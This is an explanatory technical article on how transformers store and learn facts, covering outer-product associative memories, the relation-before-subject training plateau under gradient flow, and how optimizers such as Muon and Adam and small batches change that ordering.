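# How language models learn facts: plateaus and hallucination in associative memory models

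## What is an associative memory model of factual recall?

An associative memory model of factual recall is a simplified mathematical account of how a language model stores facts in its weights and retrieves them. It represents each item in a fact, such as France or Paris, as a vector, and the fact itself as a link between those vectors, stored in a matrix. Researchers study these models because they can work out by hand how the links form during training. They can't do this for a full-size language model, so the results need to be checked against larger models.

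### From text to probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). In practice, its units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text "The capital of France is", the model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of d numbers that represents the token in all later computation.

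The embeddings then pass through the layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. An attention layer moves information between positions. At each position, it compares a query vector with key vectors from that position and earlier ones, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to compute a weighted sum of value vectors. Each value vector is the value matrix multiplied by the vector at that position. A feed-forward layer (also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately.

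To predict the next token, the model scores every token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector and that token's output vector. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The loss, measured in nats, is 0 for a probability of 1 and 0.69 for a probability of one half. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the model is trained to predict the next token on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is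 further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions with their answers.

### A memory made of outer products

The simplest associative memory is one matrix, W. Every input item x has a vector $e_x$ and every output item y has a vector $u_y$. To store France → Paris, take the outer product $u_{Paris}\,e_{France}^\top$, the table of numbers whose entry in row i, column j is the i-th entry of Paris times the j-th entry of France. To store several pairs, add their tables together:

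$$W=\sum_x u_{f(x)}\,e_x^\top$$

Here f(x) is the output that belongs with x. To recall it, the model multiplies W by the input vector for x, takes the dot product of the result with every candidate output vector, and picks the output with the highest score.

Two dimensions are enough to try it. Let France be (1, 0) and Japan (0, 1), and let Paris be (0, 1) and Tokyo (1, 0). The two outer products sum to

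$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by France gives (0, 1), the vector for Paris. Recall is perfect because the two input vectors are orthogonal (their dot product is zero), so the Japan term contributes nothing to the France query.

A third pair has to overlap with the others, since a plane has room for only two orthogonal directions. Let Egypt be (−0.6, −0.8) and Cairo (−0.8, −0.6). The matrix becomes

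$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.48&1.64\\1.36&0.48\end{pmatrix}$$

and the France query now returns (0.48, 1.36). That is no longer the vector for Paris, but the scores still come out right for all three countries:

| Query | Paris | Tokyo | Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.36 | 0.48 | −1.20 |
| Japan | 0.48 | 1.64 | −1.60 |
| Egypt | −1.20 | −1.60 | 2.00 |

Softmax turns the France row into probabilities of 67%, 28% and 5%, a loss of 0.40 nats on the correct answer.

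Adding a fourth pair, Peru at (0.8, 0.6) with Lima at (0.8, −0.6), makes this memory answer the France query incorrectly. The query now returns (1.12, 0.88), which scores 1.12 for Tokyo and 0.88 for Paris. The outer product for France is still in the sum, but Peru's vector has a dot product of 0.8 with France's, so 0.8 times Lima's vector is added to every answer about France. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, called this crosstalk.

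### Why many pairs fit in one matrix

Crosstalk is severe in two dimensions but mild in a thousand, if the vectors are drawn at random with lengths close to one. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) points out that two such vectors in d dimensions typically have a dot product of order 1/√d. When d is 1,000, this is about 0.03, so the vectors are nearly orthogonal.

Each unrelated stored pair adds a term to a wrong answer's score. The term is the product of two of these overlaps, one between input vectors and one between output vectors, so its size is about 1/d. With n stored pairs there are about n such terms, but their signs are random, so they mostly cancel and their total is about √n/d instead of n/d. The correct answer's score stays near 1.

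Suppose a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix holds 10,000 pairs. The noise on a typical wrong answer is about 0.1. Recall depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer, and the largest of 10,000 random terms is roughly 4.3 times the typical one, or 0.43, which is still well below the correct answer's signal of 1. The same matrix could hold only 1,000 pairs if the vectors had to be exactly orthogonal. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the signal with the highest-scoring wrong answer in this way to locate the limit at about d² = 2n ln n, then proves it for large random memories.

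Much of the gain comes from requiring the memory only to return something closer to the vector for Paris than to the vector for any other item on a fixed list, rather than to reproduce the Paris vector itself. The same requirement applies to a language model picking its next token from a vocabulary.

### From Kohonen to transformers

Kohonen proposed the sum of outer products as an alternative to holographic models of memory. In one simulation, he used patterns as their own keys, so that part of a pattern could call up the rest. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network that recalls patterns this way. Its on-off units update one another repeatedly until the state settles, usually on the stored pattern nearest the starting point.

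Hopfield objected that earlier linear memories respond to a blend of two inputs with a meaningless blend of two outputs. His network instead settles on one of the two. It can store only about 0.15 patterns per unit before errors become severe. Past capacity, new patterns make all the stored ones irretrievable unless the network has some way of forgetting. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), cited this associative memory in awarding Hopfield a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics.

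Factual recall is closer to Kohonen's general case than to Hopfield's, because the cue (France) differs from the target (Paris). Experiments on trained models first linked associative memory to transformers. In 2021, Geva and colleagues interpreted feed-forward layers as stores of keys and values. In 2022, Meng and colleagues intervened on models' internal computations and located many facts in the middle feed-forward layers.

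Bietti and colleagues worked out the mathematics in 2023 by treating the weight matrices of a small transformer, in both attention and the feed-forward layer, as sums of outer products between fixed random vectors. They also showed why training should produce such sums. For a single matrix with fixed embeddings, each step of gradient descent adds outer products weighted by the gap between the correct probability and the predicted one. Because all the updates take this form, nobody has to design the memory. If a model gives each of eight capitals a probability of 1/8 and then trains on France → Paris, the step strengthens the link between France and Paris in proportion to 7/8 and weakens France's link to each of the other seven capitals in proportion to 1/8.

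The model was trained on sequences of characters, not facts. Some character pairs followed the same statistics in every sequence, while others held only within one sequence. The model learned the shared statistics first and the mechanism for the sequence-specific pairs later.

### The recall task

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, turned this into a model of facts. Their task has S subjects, such as countries, and R relations, such as capital and president. Each pair of subject and relation has one answer. No answer belongs to two relations, so no capital is also a president. D is the largest number of possible answers for any relation.

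One training example comes about as follows:

1. Draw a subject and a relation, say France and capital.
2. Place them at two random positions in a sequence of fixed length.
3. Fill the other positions with random noise tokens, which carry no information, and put an end-of-sequence token last.
4. Ask for the next token, which should be Paris.

The noise represents the rest of a sentence. A successful model must therefore pick out the subject and relation from the noise and store all S × R associations. Order carries no information, and no fact follows from any other, so the model cannot derive facts by reasoning instead of storing them.

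A linear memory can answer a two-part question, such as "What is the capital of France?", because it acts on each part separately and adds the results. The vector for "France" retrieves a mixture of everything stored about France, including its capital and its president, while the vector for "capital" retrieves a mixture of all capitals. Paris scores highest because it is the only answer in both mixtures. The two contributions come from separate entries in the weights, so training could in principle fill in one set long before the other.

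*Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same task, except that every subject-relation pair has a different answer. In Nichani and colleagues' experiments, subjects can share answers, as countries can share an official language.

The most debatable assumption in this work is that embeddings are fixed. Nichani and colleagues argue that the whole network uses the embeddings, so they cannot be reshaped to suit one memory inside it. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained the embeddings too, and the model learned a different solution. Each subject's embedding contained a superposition of that subject's answers, and the feed-forward layer only selected the one that matched the relation. When they froze that layer and supplied suitable embeddings for a new set of facts, it retrieved those too. So a feed-forward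 layer can be essential to recall without storing any facts. The total number of parameters is similar either way, because the facts then take up space in the embedding table.

### What a model can score without knowing any facts

In a world of eight countries, each with its own capital and president, an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over all sixteen answers has a loss of ln 16. A model that has learned which answers are capitals, but nothing about any particular country, can lower its loss to ln 8 by giving each capital a probability of 1/8 when asked for a capital.

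| State of the model | Probability of the correct capital | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over all answers | 1/16 | 2.77 |
| Even spread over the capitals | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| Fact learned | near 1 | near 0 |
| Confident in a wrong capital | 1/100 | 4.61 |

The figure of 2.08 is the no-knowledge baseline for this relation. In general, this baseline depends on population statistics, meaning how often each answer to a relation occurs across all subjects. If four of the eight countries speak French, two Arabic and two Spanish, a model that cannot tell countries apart does best by giving those answers probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Its average loss is then 1.04 nats, the entropy of that distribution.

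*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses this baseline to measure knowledge in transformers trained on invented biographies. A model whose average loss falls below the baseline must hold some information about individual people. A model at the baseline may also know some facts. For example, it could be right about half the countries with almost no loss and confidently wrong about the rest with a loss of 4.16 nats each, and its average would still be 2.08. A loss curve at the baseline is therefore consistent with pure guessing from population statistics, but confirming this requires checking the probabilities themselves.

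### Four predictions

The first prediction is that when subjects greatly outnumber relations, the loss on answers should drop to the no-knowledge baseline, stay there for a stretch of training, and then fall towards zero. A curve that passes through the baseline without slowing, or plateaus at some other level, would count against this. The training method matters here. Li and colleagues derive that a model trained with an idealized version of Muon learns subjects and relations almost simultaneously. Muon is an optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes) that differs from plain gradient descent.

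During that plateau, the model should answer from population statistics alone. Replacing France with Japan in a question about capitals should barely change the answer probabilities, which should match how often each answer appears in the training data. If the probabilities already shift with the subject, or if much of the probability falls on presidents, the prediction is wrong even if the average loss is as expected.

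The toy models also imply that attention and feed-forward layers can both store facts. A transformer with a small feed-forward layer should still reach full recall if its attention matrices are large enough. One with small attention matrices should too, if its feed-forward layer is large enough and attention can still pick out the subject and the relation. The claim would be false if recall failed below some feed-forward layer size, no matter how large the value matrices were. Finding that pretrained models keep most facts in one type of layer would not refute the claim, which is about what the layers can do, but would make it much less relevant to those models.

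Last, facts added after the main training should be slow to learn and should damage the facts already stored. The Peru example shows how the damage can arise, since adding a new outer product to a shared matrix also changes the output for old facts. It does not explain why learning would be slow, which needs a separate argument and could be false even if the damage occurs. Evidence against the prediction would be new facts that take no more repetitions to learn than the original ones did, or a loss on old facts that stays flat while the model learns new ones without replay (mixing old training data back in).

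## Why does a toy transformer learn relations before subjects?

A relation such as "capital" occurs in many more training examples than any single country does, so a model whose weights start near zero learns the relation first. Nichani and colleagues proved this for a transformer simple enough to analyse by hand, and Li and colleagues later calculated how long each part of the learning takes.

### A transformer reduced to two sets of numbers

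To study training, Nichani and colleagues kept the recall task but reduced the transformer to one attention head with no feed-forward layer. They removed the softmax inside attention, so the attention weights no longer have to sum to one, but kept the softmax that turns the final scores into probabilities. They gave the tokens exactly orthogonal embeddings, which rules out crosstalk. They also merged the value matrix with the output matrix that follows it, and the key matrix with the query matrix.

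Every sequence ends with the same end-of-sequence token, so the merged key-query matrix comes down to one number per token, k(z), which sets how strongly the model attends to token z. The merged value-output matrix comes down to one number for each answer and token, v(a, z), which sets how much token z favours answer a. The score of an answer is a sum over the tokens in the prompt:

$$\text{score}(a)=\sum_{t}k(z_t)\,v(a,z_t)$$

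For a prompt containing "France" and "capital", the score of Paris is k(France) × v(Paris, France) plus k(capital) × v(Paris, capital), plus whatever the noise tokens add.

The model is trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so training follows a differential equation. The loss is the average over all possible examples, so the model cannot overfit to a sample. All the v's start at the same small positive number α, and all the k's start at α√(|A|+1), where |A| is the number of answers. Nichani and colleagues call this start balanced because it makes each k slightly larger than the combined length of the v's it multiplies.

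### How weights grow from near zero

Under gradient flow, the two kinds of weight drive each other:

$$\frac{dv(a,z)}{dt}=k(z)\,g(a,z),\qquad \frac{dk(z)}{dt}=\sum_a v(a,z)\,g(a,z)$$

For a subject or relation token z, g(a, z) is the share of examples that contain z, multiplied by an error. The error is the fraction of those examples in which a is the right answer, minus the average probability the model gives it in them.

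Nichani and colleagues ran an experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, so 32 answers in all. Suppose the eight answers to each relation are equally common. The untrained model gives every answer a probability of 1/32. "Capital" occurs in 1/4 of the examples, and each of the eight capitals is correct in 1/8 of those, so g is 1/4 × (1/8 − 1/32), or 0.023. "France" occurs in only 1/16 of the examples, and each of its four answers is correct in 1/4 of those, so g is 1/16 × (1/4 − 1/32), or 0.014.

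These are the values for right answers. Each token also has small negative values for the answers that never go with it. The token's overall growth rate is the square root of the sum of the squared values over all 32 answers. This rate is 0.077 for "capital" and 0.029 for "France". "France" is four times rarer than "capital", but its rate is only 2.6 times lower, because the subject leaves only four candidate answers while the relation leaves eight.

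Since each weight grows in proportion to the other, the pair grows exponentially, which magnifies a modest difference in rates. Starting from 10⁻⁵, the weights for "capital" reach a size of about 1 after 150 units of time. By then the weights for "France" have grown only about 80-fold, to 0.0008, and their contribution to any score is the product of two such numbers, less than a millionth. The weights for "France" don't reach 1 until about time 394.

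Noise tokens have no such growth. They are as common with one answer as with another, so their errors average out to zero.

### Theorems 5 and 6

Nichani and colleagues' Theorem 5 shows that the model learns every fact in the end. With the balanced start, and if no answer belongs to two relations, gradient flow eventually takes the loss below any positive level and keeps it there. The theorem holds for any number of subjects and relations, but it gives no estimate of how long this takes.

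The proof first shows that the model never stops attending to a token altogether, which could leave training stuck. The square of k(z), minus the sum of the squares of its v's, stays constant during training, so k(z) never falls below α. Next, any wrong answer to "France, capital" either never goes with France, such as Tokyo, or never goes with "capital", such as the president of France. If the model puts probability on Tokyo when France is in the prompt, no training example offsets the push to lower that probability, so the gradient cannot vanish. But the gradient does shrink towards zero over time, so the probability of every wrong answer must also shrink towards zero.

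Theorem 6 describes what happens on the way. It assumes that all subject-relation pairs are equally likely and that subjects greatly outnumber relations:

$$S\ \ge\ 8R\sqrt{2D}$$

It also assumes at least 4R√(2D) distinct noise tokens for every position in the sequence. Under these conditions, for any tolerance ε, there is a small enough α and a time T* with two properties. Until T*, every weight belonging to a subject or noise token stays below √α. And at some moment before T*, the following holds for every prompt containing the relation r:

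$$\sum_a\big(p^*(a\mid r)-\hat p(a\mid \text{prompt})\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2$$

Here p* is the population statistics and p̂ is the model's prediction. At that moment, the model answers from the relation alone. Since the bound covers every prompt, replacing France with Japan can move the list of predicted probabilities by a distance of at most 2ε. Nichani and colleagues call this the hallucination stage, though "relation-only stage" is a more neutral name.

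The theorem guarantees that such a moment occurs but does not specify how long the intermediate stage lasts. This stage may look different if subjects do not greatly outnumber relations.

### Three levels of loss

In the experiment with S = 16, R = 4 and D = 8, all weights started at 10⁻⁵. The loss began at ln 32, the value when probability is spread evenly over all the answers. It then stalled at ln 8, the no-knowledge baseline, before falling towards zero.

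Nichani and colleagues also tracked a relation-only loss, which counts any answer of the right type as correct, so that any capital will do for "France, capital". The subject-only loss does the same for any answer about France. At the three levels, these measures take the following values in nats:

| Stage | Where the probability lies | Loss | Relation-only loss | Subject-only loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
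| Start | Evenly on all 32 answers | 3.47 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Plateau | Evenly on the relation's 8 answers | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |
| End | On the right answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first drop in loss comes entirely from learning which answers belong to which relation. The subject-only loss is the same at the plateau as at the start, because one answer in eight is about France in both cases.

This experiment lies well outside the conditions of Theorem 6. With R = 4 and D = 8, the theorem requires at least 128 subjects, but the experiment had 16. The requirement is this high because the proof uses a loose upper limit on how fast subject weights can grow. With 16 subjects, that limit is 0.125, while the actual rate is 0.029. Because the limit is higher than the rate of 0.077 for relations, the proof cannot show that relations come first.

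The proof also assumes starting weights far smaller than anyone would use. For 32 answers and a loose tolerance of ε = 0.1, its constants require α to be below e^(−8,000,000). The relation-only stage evidently appears under much milder conditions than the proof assumes, at least in this small case.

Nichani and colleagues then trained a head with ordinary softmax attention and random, non-orthogonal embeddings on the same task. The relation-only loss again dropped to zero while the subject-only loss was still far from zero. This result is experimental, since neither theorem covers such a model. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) analyses how a model with non-orthogonal embeddings and a feed-forward layer trains on a finite set of examples.

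### Why the curve goes flat

At the plateau, the relation weights have nearly settled and the subject weights are close to zero. If the subject weights were exactly zero, they would stay there, because k(France) can only grow if some v(a, France) is not zero, and vice versa. This would be a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although the loss could still fall in some direction. Close to this point, the subject weights grow steadily, but the loss barely changes until they are large enough to change the scores.

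Other networks trained from small weights behave the same way. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that such networks learn the components of their task one at a time, strongest first, pausing at a saddle point before each. During each pause, the output barely changes while the next component grows from its tiny starting size. Each pause lasts for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over that size, and the move to the next saddle point is short by comparison.

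Which weights can grow first depends on the type of attention. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a model in which the key and query matrices stay near zero throughout the first stage while other weights grow. In the linear model of factual recall, k and v have to grow together, because linear attention outputs zero when k is zero. A softmax head with its key-query weights at zero already averages over all positions, so its value matrix can start learning immediately. Nichani and colleagues' softmax head may therefore have reached its plateau by a different route from the one in the proof.

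### Accuracy as a product of two parts

Li and colleagues kept the linear attention model and the orthogonal embeddings. In their version of the task, no two facts share an answer, so D equals S and Theorem 6 would require at least 128R² subjects, or 32,768 for 16 relations. Their own results for gradient flow hold whenever there are at least two subjects and two relations.

They get this from the symmetry of the task. All subjects are equally common, so if their weights start out alike, gradient flow keeps them alike. The same is true of relations. A handful of numbers then describes the whole model, and only two combinations of them affect its predictions. One is x_S, the amount that "France" adds to the score of every answer about France. The other is x_R, the amount that "capital" adds to the score of every capital. Each is an attention weight times an association weight, up to a constant,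 like the products of k and v above.

Picture the answers in a grid, with a row for each subject and a column for each relation. The prompt "France, capital" adds x_S to the France row and x_R to the capital column, and Paris, where the two cross, receives both. Softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns sums into products, so the probability of the right answer splits into two factors:

$$\text{accuracy}=\underbrace{\frac{e^{x_S}}{e^{x_S}+S-1}}_{a_S}\times\underbrace{\frac{e^{x_R}}{e^{x_R}+R-1}}_{a_R}$$

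The first factor is the probability of choosing the right row, and the second is the probability of choosing the right column. In the earlier example of eight countries and two relations, the untrained model's accuracy is 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16. Once the model has learned the relations, the second factor is close to 1, so the accuracy is about 1/8.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the accuracy, so it is a sum of two terms, −ln a_S and −ln a_R. No weight that affects one of these terms affects the other. Gradient flow therefore lowers each term as if the other did not exist. If the two weights behind each x start in balance, Li and colleagues' equations reduce to this pair:

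$$\frac{dx_S}{dt}=\frac{2\,x_S\,(1-a_S)}{\sqrt{SR(S-1)}},\qquad \frac{dx_R}{dt}=\frac{2\,x_R\,(1-a_R)}{\sqrt{SR(R-1)}}$$

Each x grows in proportion to its own size and to the error that remains in its own part. At first x is small, which limits its growth rate and makes it grow exponentially from near zero. Later the remaining error is small, so learning slows down as the model approaches full accuracy. Apart from each having its own x and error, the two equations differ only in the square root in the denominator, which sets the timescale.

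### How long each part takes

Let T_S be the time at which the subject part a_S reaches 1 − δ, where δ is the error one is willing to accept, and let w₀ be the sum of the initial attention weight and association weight. Li and colleagues start subjects and relations from the same values, so any difference in timing must come from the data. Up to a constant factor, they find

$$T_S\simeq\sqrt{SR(S-1)}\left[\ln\frac{\sqrt R\,\ln(S-1)}{w_0}+\frac{1/\delta-1}{\ln\big((1/\delta-1)(S-1)\big)}\right]$$

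Swapping S and R gives the time T_R for the relation part. The first term in the brackets is the time to get from the starting weights to an accuracy of one half. The second is the time from there to an accuracy of 1 − δ, and it becomes large when δ is small. With 64 subjects, lowering the tolerated error δ from 10% to 1% raises the second term from 1.4 to 11.3, so the last few per cent of accuracy can take longer to reach than all the rest.

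For high accuracy, the brackets are nearly the same for subjects and relations, so the ratio of the two times is close to the ratio of the square roots in front:

$$\frac{T_S}{T_R}\simeq\sqrt{\frac{S-1}{R-1}}$$

| Subjects | Relations | Subject timescale | Relation timescale | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 254 | 124 | 2.0 |
| 128 | 16 | 510 | 175 | 2.9 |
| 8,192 | 6 | 20,065 | 496 | 40 |

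The last row matches the size of the dataset of invented biographies that Li and colleagues used, which has 8,192 people and six attributes per person. The figure of 40 is rough. If the starting weights are close to 1 and moderate accuracy is enough, the logarithms in the first term lower it to about 25.

The ratio is about √(S/R) because two effects partly cancel. A given subject is S/R times rarer than a given relation, which on its own would make it S/R times slower to learn. But a subject narrows the answer to R candidates and a relation only to S, so each example is more informative about the subject, which makes up for part of the delay.

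Li and colleagues simulated the equations with S and R from 4 to 1,024 and a tolerated error of 10%. As predicted, the ratio rose with the square root of S and fell with the square root of R. It was about 2 with 64 subjects and 16 relations. They also trained the attention layer with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small random batches, without holding the weights to the symmetric pattern. The ratio scaled in the same way, so the formula doesn't depend on the artificial starting point, although the task was still the toy one.

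### Two consequences for the plateau

The model learns relations and subjects at the same time, but it learns relations faster. Under the gradient flow equations, subject weights grow from the start of training, at a rate that doesn't depend on how well the model knows the relations. If the model started with perfect relation weights, its loss would begin at the no-knowledge baseline, and it would take exactly as long to learn the subjects. The plateau is the time between when the model finishes learning the relations and when it finishes learning the subjects.

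This also explains why smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, shrinking all the starting weights tenfold adds about 590 units of time to subject learning and about 300 to relation learning, so the gap between them widens by about 290. If relations outnumbered subjects, the order would reverse, and the model would learn to limit its answers to facts about France before it learned to pick out the fact the prompt asked for.

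More subjects also make the plateau longer, both in absolute time and relative to the first stage. The subject timescale, √(SR(S−1)), is close to S√R, so doubling the number of subjects roughly doubles the time it takes to learn them. The relation timescale is close to R√S, so it grows only with the square root of S. In the table, going from 64 to 128 subjects raises the subject timescale from 254 to 510 and the relation timescale from 124 to 175.

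The training time grows linearly with the number of subjects, S, because each subject appears in only one example out of S. A training time proportional to S therefore gives each subject about the same number of appearances, however many subjects there are. On this account, adding people to a dataset makes each one appear less often but no harder to learn. The result is specific to gradient flow, and other optimizers give different times.

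It also depends on every fact having its own answer. When subjects share answers, a relation narrows the field further, and the early growth rates from Nichani and colleagues' model show the effect. If the D answers to each relation are equally common, relation weights start out growing faster than subject weights by a factor of

$$\frac{S}{R}\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{D-1}}$$

For 16 subjects and 4 relations, this factor is 1.8 if every subject has its own answer, 2.6 if there are eight answers per relation, and 6.9 if there are only two, as with which side of the road a country drives on. Shared answers should therefore separate the stages more sharply than Li and colleagues' ratio implies. It is harder to say how much longer the plateau would last, because the accuracy no longer splits into a row and a column once several subjects have the same answer.

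## Does the plateau depend on the optimizer, the embeddings and the amount of data?

The plateau depends heavily on the optimizer. Plain gradient descent learns relations well before subjects, an idealized Muon learns both at nearly the same time, and an idealized Adam can learn them in either order, depending on the embeddings. With limited data, attention may fail to find the relevant token at all.

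The choice of optimizer matters because developers rarely train large language models with plain gradient descent. Adam has long been the default, and DeepSeek used Muon for DeepSeek-V4. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) notes that nobody yet knows how to train at that scale with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), because the runs become unstable.

### What Muon and Adam do to a gradient

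Any matrix is a sum of outer products between mutually orthogonal directions, each multiplied by a strength called a singular value. Muon takes the gradient of a weight matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to one before updating the weights:

$$G=U\Sigma V^\top\quad\longrightarrow\quad UV^\top$$

Suppose the gradient contains the link France → Paris with strength 0.9 and the link Japan → Tokyo with strength 0.1, and the vectors are orthogonal. Gradient descent strengthens the first link nine times as much as the second, while Muon strengthens both equally.

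In practice, Muon also averages the gradient over recent steps, and it sets the singular values only approximately to one to save computation. Li and colleagues leave out the averaging, set the singular values to exactly one, and make the steps infinitely small. They call the result spectral gradient flow.

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. When the steps are tiny, the gradient barely changes between them, so this ratio is close to +1 or −1. The update then depends only on the gradient's sign, and every weight moves at the same speed. This limit is called sign gradient flow.

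### Why Muon closes the gap

In the linear attention model, x_S and x_R are the amounts the subject and the relation add to a matching answer's score. Each is a scaled product of an attention weight and an association weight.

At the start of gradient flow, the relation part of the value matrix's gradient is √(S/R) times as strong as the subject part. For 64 subjects and 16 relations, this factor is 2. Muon removes it, so the association weights for subjects and relations grow at the same constant speed. The attention weights grow at different speeds, but the constants in x_S and x_R cancel the difference. If the starting weights are negligible, Li and colleagues' equations give the same early growth for both:

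$$x_S\approx x_R\approx\frac{t^2}{\sqrt{2SR}}$$

What still differs is how far each has to grow. To pick the right subject half the time, x_S must reach ln(S − 1), while x_R needs only ln(R − 1), because there are fewer wrong relations to outscore. The ratio of the learning times is therefore roughly

$$\frac{T_S}{T_R}\simeq\sqrt{\frac{\ln(S-1)}{\ln(R-1)}}$$

This ratio is 1.2 for 64 subjects and 16 relations. For 8,192 people with six attributes, it is 2.4, compared with roughly 25 to 40 under gradient flow. The ratio tends to 1 as the target accuracy rises. In Li and colleagues' simulations, it stayed close to 1 for every S and R they tried. The unit of time depends on the learning rate, so only the ratios can be compared across optimizers.

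Muon also removes the slowdown near full accuracy, which happens because the gradient shrinks with the error. It discards the overall size of the gradient, so the association weights keep growing at full speed however small the error is. Subjects and relations share an attention update of fixed total size, and whichever is behind gets more of it. As a result, x_S and x_R keep growing, and the error falls exponentially as they grow. With 64 subjects, cutting the tolerated error from 10% to 1% increases the time to learn subjects by only about 17%.

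These results rely on subjects and relations starting from the same values. Li and colleagues' analysis of gradient flow relies on this less, because in that analysis the two don't affect each other.

### With Adam, the order depends on the embeddings

If every embedding is rotated in the same way, gradient flow and spectral gradient flow produce a rotated copy of the same training run, with identical predictions, but sign gradient flow does not. For example, suppose the gradient is (3, 1), where the first number belongs to a common fact and the second to a rare one. The signs are (1, 1), so both facts get the same update. In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (2.8, −1.4), and its signs are (1, −1). Rotated back to the original axes, that step is (1.4, 0), so the rare fact gets no update.

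Li and colleagues compared one-hot and Hadamard embeddings, both of which are exactly orthogonal. A one-hot vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each token has its own coordinate. Hadamard vectors spread each token over all the coordinates, in patterns of plus and minus signs. For four tokens, they are ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1).

Subjects, relations and answers can each have either kind, which makes eight combinations. In five of them, the ratio of learning times is about 1, ignoring logarithms. The table shows one of these and the two most extreme cases:

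| Subject vectors | Relation vectors | Answer vectors | Subject time ÷ relation time | With S = 64, R = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | One-hot | One-hot | about 1 | 1 |
| Hadamard | One-hot | Hadamard | about √R | 4 |
| One-hot | Hadamard | Hadamard | about 1/√S | 1/8 |

In the second row, the gap is wider than under gradient flow, where the ratio is 2. In the third row, the model learns subjects first, so it would go through a subject-only stage instead of a relation-only one.

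Part of the difference comes from attention. With one-hot relation vectors, each of the 16 relations has its own attention weight, which grows at full speed. The 16 Hadamard vectors cancel in every coordinate except the first, so attention to relations as a group depends on a single weight. That weight also grows at full speed, but all 16 relations share its effect, so each gains attention a quarter as fast as with one-hot vectors.

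Real embeddings are neither one-hot nor Hadamard. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the vectors for 3,000 facts inside Meta's Llama 3 8B language model and found that the angles between them averaged close to 90 degrees. But the vectors in all eight of Li and colleagues' cases are exactly orthogonal, so knowing the angles isn't enough to predict what Adam will do. The toy theory therefore makes no single prediction about the plateau under Adam, the most common optimizer.

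### From the equations to a small language model

Li and colleagues also trained their single attention layer with the practical versions of Muon and Adam, for 50,000 steps with batches of 128 examples, and averaged the results over three random starts. With Muon, Adam and SGD, the ratio of learning times changed with S and R as the equations predict. Only SGD slowed down near full accuracy.

The most realistic test used a 35-million-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model. The data were questions and answers covering 49,152 equally common facts about 8,192 fictional people, with six attributes each: date of birth, birthplace, university, major, employer and workplace. Each attribute had four question templates for training and two others for testing.

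Li and colleagues separately counted how often the model gave an answer belonging to the wrong person (subject error) and how often it gave the wrong kind of answer. Under SGD, the subject error barely fell before step 10,000. It fell much earlier under Muon, with AdamW (a common variant of Adam) in between. After step 30,000, accuracy was similar under all three optimizers.

The relation error was far below the subject error under all three optimizers. So the model learned subjects sooner with Muon, but still not at the same time as relations. This fits the theory reasonably well, since even spectral gradient flow learns relations somewhat earlier when there are 8,192 subjects and only six relations. The optimizer affected how soon this model learned the facts much more than how many it knew in the end.

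### Small batches can bring the stages back

Spectral gradient flow uses the exact average gradient over all facts, whereas real training estimates it from a batch. In gradient descent, the errors in these estimates average out because each step is proportional to the gradient. Muon's steps are not proportional to the gradient, so the errors may not average out. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that noise from small batches can restore staged learning.

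In the simplest case, a single number, Muon's update is just the sign of the gradient. Without noise, gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 both give a step of 1. With random noise of standard deviation 1, the sign is often wrong, so the average steps are 0.08 and 0.16. The average step is then proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent, so the stronger component gets ahead.

Jacobs and Burkholz proved this for linear networks that learn to reproduce a matrix. In their experiment with Muon, the network learned the components of the matrix in parallel when each step used all the data, and one after another when each step used a small batch. Their equations predicted a milder separation between the components than the experiment showed, possibly because the equations model the noise too simply.

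The evidence from language models is weaker. In a 162-million-parameter Llama model, a fourfold increase in batch size raised the effective rank of the weights, a measure of how many directions they use, by 0.6%. That fits the theory, but it is a measurement of the finished model and doesn't show the order in which the model learned. Li and colleagues' attention layer followed the noise-free predictions even with batches of 128, so small batches don't always restore the stages. Training on the biographies with several batch sizes would test whether small batches restore the stages when a model learns facts.

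### Rare facts and shared rules

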